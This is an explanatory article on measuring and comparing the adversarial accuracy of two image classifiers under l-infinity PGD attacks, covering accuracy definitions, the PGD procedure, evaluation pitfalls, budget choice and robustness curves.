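# Comparing the adversarial accuracy of two networks under l-infinity PGD attacks

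## What is measured when two networks are attacked?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. It has been studied most in image classification, where a change often too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Researchers described the effect in 2013, and by 2021 the literature had grown to more than 3,000 papers, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of attack-resistant networks. A common experiment is to train two networks that differ in one respect, attack both in the same way, and compare the share of test images that each still labels correctly.

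### Classifiers, losses and attacks

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and assigns it one of $K$ classes. A neural network first computes one score per class. Researchers call these scores logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit:

$$c(x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x).$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the true class $y$, and is usually the cross-entropy, $L(x,y) = -\ln p_y$. For example, if three classes have logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the first is the true class, its probability is 0.66 and the loss is 0.42. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and alters the image to raise the loss. If the altered image has logits 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1,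 the loss rises to 0.99 and the network predicts the wrong class.

An attack can raise the loss without causing an error, and accuracy counts only whether the predicted label is right. If the loss is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), the true class has more than half the probability, so the label must be right. If the loss is above $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the label must be wrong. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong.

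An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three versions of this definition. In each, the network gives the altered image a label that differs from a reference: the label it gave the original, the correct label for the altered image, or the true class of the original. The three versions nearly coincide when the network is accurate and the change is very small, but they differ on images that the network mislabels before any alteration. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that papers differ on whether to count such images, a choice that affects the percentages they report.

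Most comparisons assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the whole network, weights included, and can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. The alternative is black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit images and read the answers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong label, say "lorry" for a picture of a frog. A network can therefore withstand a targeted attack and still be easy to fool, which is why the untargeted version is the natural one for measuring accuracy. (An attacker with an untargeted goal may still run targeted searches, one wrong class at a time, as a means to it.)

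"The same attack" on two networks means the same procedure with the same settings. The altered images differ, because a white-box attacker computes them from each network's own gradients. Testing one network on images altered to fool another is a different experiment, called a transfer attack, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports its success rate separately.

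### Three accuracies

The attacker needs a limit, or he could simply replace the frog with a lorry. The usual limit is an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the set of all images in which no single pixel value has moved by more than a budget $\epsilon$:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon\}.$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually write the budget as a fraction of 255. At 8/255, the attacker may change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

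Now take $N$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, and write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = y_i].$$

Adversarial accuracy depends on a stated attack $A$, which turns each image $x_i$ into some $A(x_i)$ inside the ball. It is the share of images that the network classifies correctly both before and after:

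$$R_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } c(A(x_i)) = y_i].$$

Worst-case accuracy mentions no attack at all. It is the share of images that nothing in the ball can make the network misclassify:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)].$$

Papers use "robust accuracy" for both $W$ and $R_A$. *RobustBench* uses it for $W$, as do Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, while *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it for $R_A$ under one fixed attack. In a results table, the term almost always means $R_A$.

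Nobody can compute $W$ directly for a network of realistic size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number settings. The ball around one image therefore holds up to $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$. There are better methods than checking every image, but Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time) even for networks with a single layer.

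Researchers search the ball instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the search as a maximisation: find the $x'$ in the ball with the highest loss. Their tool was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps to raise the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A search of this kind can end in two ways, and the two are not equally informative. If it finds a misclassified image, the matter is settled for that test image: an adversarial example exists, because there it is. If it finds none, either there is none or the search missed it. So every image that counts towards $W$ also counts towards $R_A$, but not the other way round, and

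$$W \le R_A \le C.$$

Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, but can only show that some attacks failed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) adds that accuracy under even the best current attacks is still an upper bound, since a stronger attack may be undiscovered.

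Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and the gap between them can be small or large. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list a ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, that was trained to resist attack and classifies 71.0% of 1,000 ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy on the same images falls to 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and to 42.2% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks in which an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. At least 4.3 of the 46.5 points therefore came from images that could be broken but that PGD failed to break. AutoAttack's figure is also an upper bound. For one unusual network, Croce and colleagues lowered it from 18.50% to 7.40% by restarting one of the four attacks 30 times instead of running it once.

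The bound is guaranteed to be exact only when it is zero. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* describes a network trained in the ordinary way that got 0 of 10,000 test images right under 20-step PGD, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Its worst-case accuracy at those budgets is therefore also zero.

Accuracy under a PGD attack is only an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, so the difference between two networks' measured accuracies does not bound the difference between their worst-case accuracies. If one network scores 50% under attack and another 48%, their worst-case accuracies might be 45% and 47%, which reverses the order.

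### Why researchers compare pairs

A network's size, architecture, training data and training schedule can all affect its adversarial accuracy, so it is hard to tell what caused a single result. Researchers therefore build pairs of networks that differ only in the layer type or training penalty under study, and measure the difference in their adversarial accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) shows how much an unmatched comparison can mislead. Bunzel measured how much clean accuracy networks lose through adversarial training (training on attacked images), using a sample that included 98 networks trained this way for CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary network on record, but only 7.6 points below that of an ordinary network with the same or a closely related architecture. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from comparing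 different architectures. The matching was still rough, since only 41 of the 96 matches he could make were exact.

A gap in adversarial accuracy between paired networks can be evidence for two different claims. The first is that one trained network has a higher worst-case accuracy $W$ than the other, or $W_1 > W_2$. The second is that one design or training method tends to produce more robust networks than another, or $\mathbb{E}[W \mid \text{method 1}] > \mathbb{E}[W \mid \text{method 2}]$, where the expectation is over all the networks that each method might have produced. A method can produce many networks, each with a different $W$, because training begins from random weights and usually presents the images in random order. An engineer choosing between two finished networks needs only the first claim. A paper that recommends a new layer is making the second, often based on one trained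 network for each method.

A claim about methods also requires the two networks to differ only in the method being compared. In Reznik and colleagues' list, a ViT-B/16 transformer has 52.2% accuracy under PGD, 5.7 points more than the ResNet-101. This is decent evidence that this ViT is more robust than this ResNet, but poor evidence that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, because the ViT has almost twice as many parameters and was trained for longer, with a different optimiser and stronger data augmentation.

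### Clean accuracy and retention

Even in a well-matched pair, adversarial accuracy mixes two things. A network can lose an image because the attack broke it, or because it had the image wrong to begin with. Call the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack its retention, $S$. Then

$$R_A = C \times S.$$

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the same identity with $1 - \text{ASR}$ in place of $S$, where ASR is the attack success rate on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

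Consider network A, with 95% clean accuracy and 40% retention, and network B, with 92% and 41.3%. Out of 10,000 test images, A gets 9,500 right and the attack breaks 5,700 of them. B gets 9,200 right and loses 5,400. Each has 3,800 left, so both score 38.0% and the gap is zero, although B resists better on the images it gets right. An exact way to split any gap is

$$R_1 - R_2 = \bar{S}\,(C_1 - C_2) + \bar{C}\,(S_1 - S_2),$$

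where the bars denote averages over the two networks. Here A gains 1.2 points from its clean accuracy and gives back 1.2 points through its lower retention.

The same arithmetic applies to real networks. The ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues tabulate include a Swin-B transformer, whose accuracy falls from 79.1% clean to 55.6% under PGD, and a smaller ConvNeXt-T convolutional network, whose accuracy falls from 73.4% to 55.1%. The two are not a matched pair. The Swin-B's half-point lead under PGD is a 4.1-point advantage from clean accuracy minus a 3.6-point disadvantage from retention, which is 70.3% for the Swin-B and 75.1% for the ConvNeXt-T. Retention depends on the attack as much as adversarial accuracy does. With AutoAttack instead of PGD, the ConvNeXt-T's lead in retention shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.1.

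Some researchers conclude that retention is the better measure. *RobustBlack* (2024) argues that adversarial accuracy reflects a network's starting accuracy as much as its robustness, and uses attack success rate instead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) divides by clean accuracy for a similar reason. But retention can rise either because a network resists attacks better or because it has stopped classifying fragile images correctly, and the percentage alone does not distinguish the two. If network A were damaged so that, even without an attack, it mislabeled 300 of the images that the attack would have broken anyway, its clean accuracy would fall to 92%. It would still classify the same 3,800 images correctly under attack, so its retention would rise to 41.3%. A would then have exactly B's figures, although the damage had not improved it. Comparing the two networks only on images that both classify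 correctly distinguishes better resistance from the loss of fragile images.

The denominator of a published success rate also needs checking. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide the successes of an untargeted attack by the number of images the network classified correctly before the attack, so one minus their rate is retention. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* divides by all images and counts those already misclassified as successes, so one minus its rate is the accuracy left after the attack. The attack's success rate is 60.0% against A and 58.7% against B under the first definition, and 62.0% against both under the second.

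Which number to use depends on the question. Worst-case accuracy measures how often a network is right when every image is attacked, and adversarial accuracy $R_A$ is the available estimate of it, though it errs on the high side. For testing whether a new layer or penalty makes correct answers harder to overturn, comparing the two networks' retention on the images they both classify correctly comes closer. When choosing which network to deploy, clean accuracy $C$ also matters. If a fraction $q$ of images is attacked and the attackers do no better than the test attack, the expected accuracy is $(1-q)\,C + q\,R_A$. By that measure A beats B at every value of $q$ below 1, even though A has lower retention.

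## How does an untargeted PGD attack run, step by step?

PGD repeats a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. It then moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

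$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),$$

where the sign is +1, −1 or 0. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this single step with a budget of 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, which replaces FGSM's one large step with many small ones. They started at the clean image, moved each pixel value by 1/255 per step, recomputed the gradient after every step, and clipped any value that had left the ball. They compared the two attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at a budget of 2/255, but raising the budget to 32/255 made little further difference. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM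 at budgets below 48/255. Dong and colleagues used it in their benchmark.

Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point inside the ball, so that repeated runs on the same image search from different points. They also argued that PGD can represent all first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss.

### The algorithm

Given a clean image $x$ with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its true class $y$, a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $T$, the attack runs as follows.

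1. For each pixel value, draw a random number uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and add it to the clean value. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the starting point $x^0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, $g^t = \nabla_x L(x^t, y)$.
3. Add $\alpha$ to each pixel value whose gradient is positive and subtract $\alpha$ from each one whose gradient is negative.
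4. Clip to the ball: set any value more than $\epsilon$ away from its clean value to the nearest value within $\epsilon$.
5. Clip to valid pixel values: set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
6. Check the predicted label, then go back to the gradient computation until the attack has taken $T$ steps.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as planned. The image counts as broken if any run finds a wrong label.

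One formula covers the step and both clips, for pixel value $j$:

$$x_j^{t+1} = \min\{1,\; x_j + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_j - \epsilon,\; x_j^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_j^t)\}\}.$$

The attack climbs the loss, so the word "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. The only label in the procedure is the true class, which is what makes the attack untargeted. For a targeted attack, a researcher puts the desired wrong class in place of $y$ and steps so as to lower the loss. (The update that Mądry and colleagues printed has the gradient at $x$, without the step index. Read literally, it would send every step in the same direction, so the index matters.)

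This example shows how clipping affects one pixel value when $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$. Its clean value is 100/255, and the random start adds 5/255, which makes it 105/255. If the gradient is positive at the next two steps, the first step raises the total change to +7/255. The second would raise it to +9/255, which is outside the ball, so the attack clips it to +8/255, and the pixel value becomes 108/255. The change stays at +8/255 while the gradient remains positive and drops to +6/255 at the first step where the gradient is negative. If the clean value were 250/255 instead, the same random start would bring it to 255/255, the maximum valid value, and neither upward step could raise it.

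### Why the step uses only the sign

Near the current point, the loss after a small move $d$ is roughly linear in that move:

$$L(x^t + d, y) \approx L(x^t, y) + \sum_j g_j d_j.$$

Suppose no pixel value may move by more than $\alpha$. Each term $g_j d_j$ involves only one pixel value, so the attack can maximise each term separately. The largest value of $g_j d_j$ is $\alpha |g_j|$, and the attack reaches it with $d_j = \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_j)$. Adding up the terms gives the largest possible rise in the linearised loss:

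$$\max_{|d_j| \le \alpha} \sum_j g_j d_j = \alpha \sum_j |g_j| = \alpha \lVert g \rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The clipped sign step still increases the linearised loss as much as any allowed step can, because the ball and the valid range also limit each pixel value separately.

Because the step ignores the size of the gradient, a pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This is efficient under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits how far each pixel value can move but not how many can move, so many tiny contributions can add up. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, if every gradient entry has size 0.01, a sign step of 2/255 raises the linearised loss by 0.24. If each pixel value instead moved by 2/255 in a random direction, the contributions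 would mostly cancel, and the linearised loss would typically change by about 0.004.

### When one step is enough

The derivation treats the loss as linear, and for some classifiers a closely related quantity is exactly linear over the whole ball. Define the margin as the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so that a positive margin means a correct label. Consider a two-class classifier with three inputs, whose margin is a constant plus $0.5x_1 - 1.0x_2 + 0.25x_3$, and set $\epsilon = 0.1$. The most damaging change lowers $x_1$ by 0.1, raises $x_2$ by 0.1 and lowers $x_3$ by 0.1. The margin falls by

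$$0.1 \times (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.25) = 0.175,$$

and no other change in the ball can lower it by more. If the clean margin is 0.15, the attack brings it down to −0.025 and breaks the image. If the clean margin is 0.20, the attack leaves 0.025 and the image survives. (This assumes that none of the three inputs is so close to 0 or 1 that the valid range gets in the way.)

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so the loss rises as the margin falls. Because the classifier is linear, the gradient has the same signs at every point of the ball. FGSM therefore reaches the worst corner in one step, and PGD reaches the same corner in several steps and stays there. Adversarial accuracy under either attack thus equals worst-case accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case on real data by training a logistic regression classifier to tell the digits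 3 and 7 apart. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after one FGSM step with a budget of 0.25.

Extra steps can help only if the signs of the gradient change somewhere in the ball, and that requires curvature (or, in a network made of linear pieces, a bend). Suppose that moving one pixel value by $d$ gives the margin

$$m(d) = 3\,|d - 0.05| - 0.05,$$

with a budget of 0.1 as before. The clean margin is 0.10 and falls at first as $d$ grows, so FGSM moves the pixel value by the full 0.1. By then the margin has passed its lowest point and climbed back to 0.10, and FGSM reports that the image survives. PGD with steps of 0.03, started for simplicity at the clean image, reaches a margin of 0.01 after one step and −0.02 after two. It has broken the image by stopping inside the dip that FGSM jumped over.

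Real networks are not linear over such distances. Many are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and are linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a clean image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive PGD steps, which would be exactly 1 for the linear classifier above. For two networks of the same design, adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, the average at the first step was 0.76 with a training budget of 0.1 and 0.20 with a budget of 0.2. A single sign step is therefore much less reliable on the second network than on the first.

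This can reverse a comparison. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same wide architecture, one on images altered by FGSM and the other on images altered by PGD. At a budget of 8/255 they measured the following accuracies.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

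The FGSM-trained network is 39.0 points more accurate than the other network under FGSM, but 45.8 points less accurate under PGD. Its accuracy under FGSM is higher than its clean accuracy because it learned to recognise the narrow set of alterations that FGSM produces.

### Do different starting points lead to the same result?

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby, and miss a higher one elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack repeatedly from random points. In 20 runs on the same image, the loss rose similarly each time and levelled off after a few steps. They then took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising. For any one image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers.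 This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the latter ended at much lower losses.

The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two. The ball therefore held many separate maxima with nearly equal loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying on the gradient of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist in places gradient methods rarely reach.

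The evidence is good, but it covers only ten images, and all the runs maximized the same loss. A defect in the gradients would affect every run alike, so agreement among 100,000 runs cannot rule one out. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later used AutoAttack to test the conjecture on a much wider range of networks. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own networks fell modestly, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. But on another CIFAR-10 network, an improved version of PGD that still maximized the cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 89.48%, while a gradient attack that maximized a different loss left 0.00%. The conjecture is therefore false as a claim about all networks, though it is closer to the truth for networks trained against PGD.

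Nearly equal losses do not guarantee the same label, either. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a slight difference in the final loss can determine whether the network labels it correctly. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 90.4% after 20 such runs. Restarts alone lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, more than many of the gaps researchers report between paired networks.

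### What must be identical for both networks

Papers usually report the budget, step size, step count and number of restarts. They often omit four other details, and a difference in any one of them can by itself create a gap between the two networks' measured adversarial accuracies.

Both networks should be in evaluation mode during the attack and the final count. During training, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, dropout is off and batch normalisation uses fixed averages from training. If an experimenter leaves one network in training mode, its outputs depend partly on chance or on which images share a batch, and the attack follows gradients that change from one step to the next. Randomness can also make the measured accuracy vary between runs. For one network that is random by design,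 Croce and Hein found that accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.85 points across runs, even though they averaged 20 gradient computations at every step of the PGD-type attacks.

Input scaling can change the budget without anyone noticing. Many networks receive normalised images, which the code produces by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on the normalised values allows a change of only 2/255 in the image. The simplest safeguard is to treat normalisation as the network's first layer, so that the attack works on raw pixel values. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 that Goodfellow and colleagues used applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with 0.1 on the raw scale.

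The third detail is which point along the path counts as the attack's result. In the one-pixel example, the slope reverses after the second step, so PGD goes back to a displacement of 0.03 and then keeps alternating between 0.03 and 0.06. The network is wrong only at 0.06, so an experimenter who checks only the last point would record a successful attack after 20 steps and a failed one after 21. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the network. Their remedy was to keep track of the best point along the path.

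The best point must be chosen by misclassification first and by loss second. For example, with three classes, a point that gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each is classified correctly, with a loss of 0.92. A point that gives the true class 0.45, one wrong class 0.50 and the other 0.05 is misclassified, but its loss is only 0.80. Keeping only the highest-loss point would discard the successful attack. It is safer to count an image as broken if the network misclassifies any point on the path.

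The way restarts are combined also affects the reported accuracy. Suppose two runs on the same 100 images each leave 48 correct, but only 45 images stay correct in both. Counting image by image, where an image must survive every run, gives 45%, while averaging the two runs gives 48%. Only the first method counts every image that the attack broke in either run as a failure. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses this method, with three restarts and the worst outcome kept for each image. If a researcher takes one network's figure from a paper that averages and computes the other's image by image, two equally robust networks can appear to be three points apart.

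## How should the budget be chosen, and does the ranking hold at other budgets?

Most papers take their budget from earlier papers. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The choice matters when comparing two networks because the one that does better at 8/255 may do worse at 2/255.

### Where the customary budgets come from

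Mądry and colleagues reported their networks' accuracy at the MNIST and CIFAR-10 values in 2017. The ImageNet value is less settled. Three of the ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues benchmarked in 2019 targeted a budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no stated reasons for the usual budgets. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports the same about 0.03, a common budget for colour images. The usual motivation is that an image's true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. This can only set an upper limit, because if it holds at one budget, it also holds at every smaller one. Sometimes the budget is a software default. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) ran PGD and three other attacks at 8/255, the default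 in the torchattacks library, and lists a sweep over budgets as the most informative robustness check missing from its design.

Risse and colleagues also measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images of different classes, and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. If two such images are a distance $D$ apart, the image halfway between them is within $D/2$ of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so at a budget of $D/2$ it must fail on at least one of the two. Perfect worst-case accuracy is therefore impossible from a budget of about 0.44 on MNIST, 0.18 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.135 on CIFAR-10 and 0.035 on the traffic signs. The customary budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10 are below these limits, but 0.3 would be far too large for the traffic signs. The limits come from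 the closest pair of images, so a classifier might fail on very few images at a budget just above them. At 0.5, however, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right about more than one class.

Another objection is that 8/255 is too large to be realistic. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and then tried to detect the altered images from their frequency spectrum. One simple detector caught every image AutoAttack had altered at 8/255 but missed 53% of those altered by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. AutoAttack was not designed to evade the detector, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. The result concerns whether such attacks would succeed in practice, not which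 of two networks resists them better.

### Small differences in units

Papers write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8/255, 0.031 or 0.03, but 0.031 is about 7.9/255 and 0.03 is 7.65/255. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Risse and colleagues tested lost 24 points of accuracy between 4/255 and 8/255, or 6 points for each 1/255. At that rate, using 0.031 instead of 8/255 would raise the measured accuracy by about 0.6 points, and using 0.03 would raise it by about 2.1. A researcher who takes one network's accuracy from a paper that used 0.03 and measures the other's at 8/255 could therefore find a two-point gap caused only by rounding.

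Enforcing the budget on normalised values instead of raw ones causes a larger error, which can differ between the two networks. If one network's code divides pixel values by 0.25 and the other's by 0.20, a budget of 8/255 on the normalised values allows changes of up to 2/255 in the first network's images and 1.6/255 in the second's. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) avoids the problem by reversing the normalisation before the attack.

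### Floor and ceiling effects

A budget can be so large that both networks fail on nearly every image (a floor effect), or so small that both keep almost all of their clean accuracy (a ceiling effect). In either case, the difference in adversarial accuracy is weak evidence of which network resists attack better.

Suppose network B has 90% clean accuracy and loses half of its remaining accuracy with each additional 1/255 of budget. Network A has the same clean accuracy, but an attacker needs a 20% larger change than for B to cause an error on each correctly classified image. Although this 20% advantage is constant across images, the gap in accuracy is 1.0 percentage point at a budget of 0.1/255, 5.5 points at 1/255 and 0.5 points at 8/255.

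The adversarial accuracy of ordinarily trained networks falls quickly to zero as the budget grows. The one that Risse and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had 40% adversarial accuracy at 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. If a new layer made such a network slightly more robust, a test at 8/255 would probably not detect it. Khan and colleagues compared six MNIST classifiers, three of which they trained with a penalty on how far the network's internal representation moves when the image changes slightly. All six had clean accuracies between 97.8% and 98.5%, and their accuracies under PGD were also close at small budgets. At 0.20, the best penalised classifier still had about 53% accuracy, while the three unpenalised ones were near zero. A test at 0.20 therefore shows the benefit of the penalty for the best classifier, but it can't be used to rank the three unpenalised ones.

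Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) avoided both effects in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* by choosing a separate budget for each network, so that the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy. For untargeted attacks, the budgets ranged from 0.33 for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network down to 0.0006 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The smaller budget is about 0.15/255, much less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store. The accuracy left by the best attack varied widely around 50%, from 31.2% to 69.5% depending on the network.

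Brendel and colleagues compared attacks on the same network, so the budget could differ from one network to another. Two networks being compared with each other need the same budget. A reasonable adaptation is to use images outside the test set to find the budget at which the networks' average adversarial accuracy is near 50%.

### The robustness curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed treating robustness as a function of the budget. For a test image $x_i$, let $d^*(x_i)$ be its minimal perturbation, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that makes the network misclassify it, and set $d^*(x_i) = 0$ if the network already misclassifies it. Worst-case accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is then

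$$W(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[d^*(x_i) > \epsilon].$$

The robustness curve is the graph of this function. Göpfert and colleagues plot the error, $1 - W(\epsilon)$, so their curves rise. The accuracy curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. An attack finds a perturbation at least as large as the minimal one, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve.

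The simplest way to measure the accuracy curve is to run PGD at many budgets. Khan and colleagues used 41 budgets from 0 to 0.4 for MNIST, and 35 from 0 to 17/255 for CIFAR-10. PGD sometimes fails at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one, which would make the curve rise. Counting an image as broken at every budget above the smallest one at which the attack succeeded prevents this. Dong and colleagues instead used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack works on each image. This takes fewer runs, but it can miss a success if the attack does not succeed consistently as the budget grows. A third option is a minimum-norm attack, which searches directly for the smallest successful perturbation and so yields the whole curve at once.

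The number and size of PGD steps must suit each budget, or the attack may be strong at one end of the budget range and weak at the other.

### A ranking that reverses

Risse and colleagues plotted these curves for several small convolutional networks with the same architecture but different training methods. The table gives the networks' adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, calculated as 100% minus the reported error.

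| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Robust-loss training minimises an upper bound on the loss that any attack in the ball could cause. The margin penalties push the decision boundary away from the training images, and the last method does this for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms at once.

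Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. It beats robust-loss training by 5 points at the smaller budget and loses to it by 19 at the larger, so a paper that tested at only one of them would miss the reversal. Its last place at 8/255 is less certain than its fall from first, because it trails the two-norm penalty by only one point there. All these figures are upper bounds from one attack, run at a library's default settings. The 19-point deficit would disappear if PGD overstated the robust-loss network's accuracy by 19 points more than the adversarially trained network's, which is possible but would be a large error.

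The order can change more than once. Risse and colleagues proved that, for any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Their proof puts the data on a line and gives each classifier one boundary. The boundaries are far apart, with class 0 images to the left of both and class 1 images to the right of both. Small perturbations can push class 0 images over the left boundary and class 1 images over the right one, but can't push either group over the farther boundary. Each classifier's accuracy under these perturbations therefore depends on how far one class is from its boundary, and these distances can be chosen independently for the two classes.

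In an example with seven images, two images of class 0 lie 1.5 from the left boundary and two more lie 3.5 from it. One image of class 1 lies 0.5 from the right boundary and two more lie 2.5 from it. Both classifiers label all seven images correctly before the attack, and the number of images each still labels correctly at each budget is as follows.

| Budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
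| Classifier with the left boundary | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Classifier with the right boundary | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

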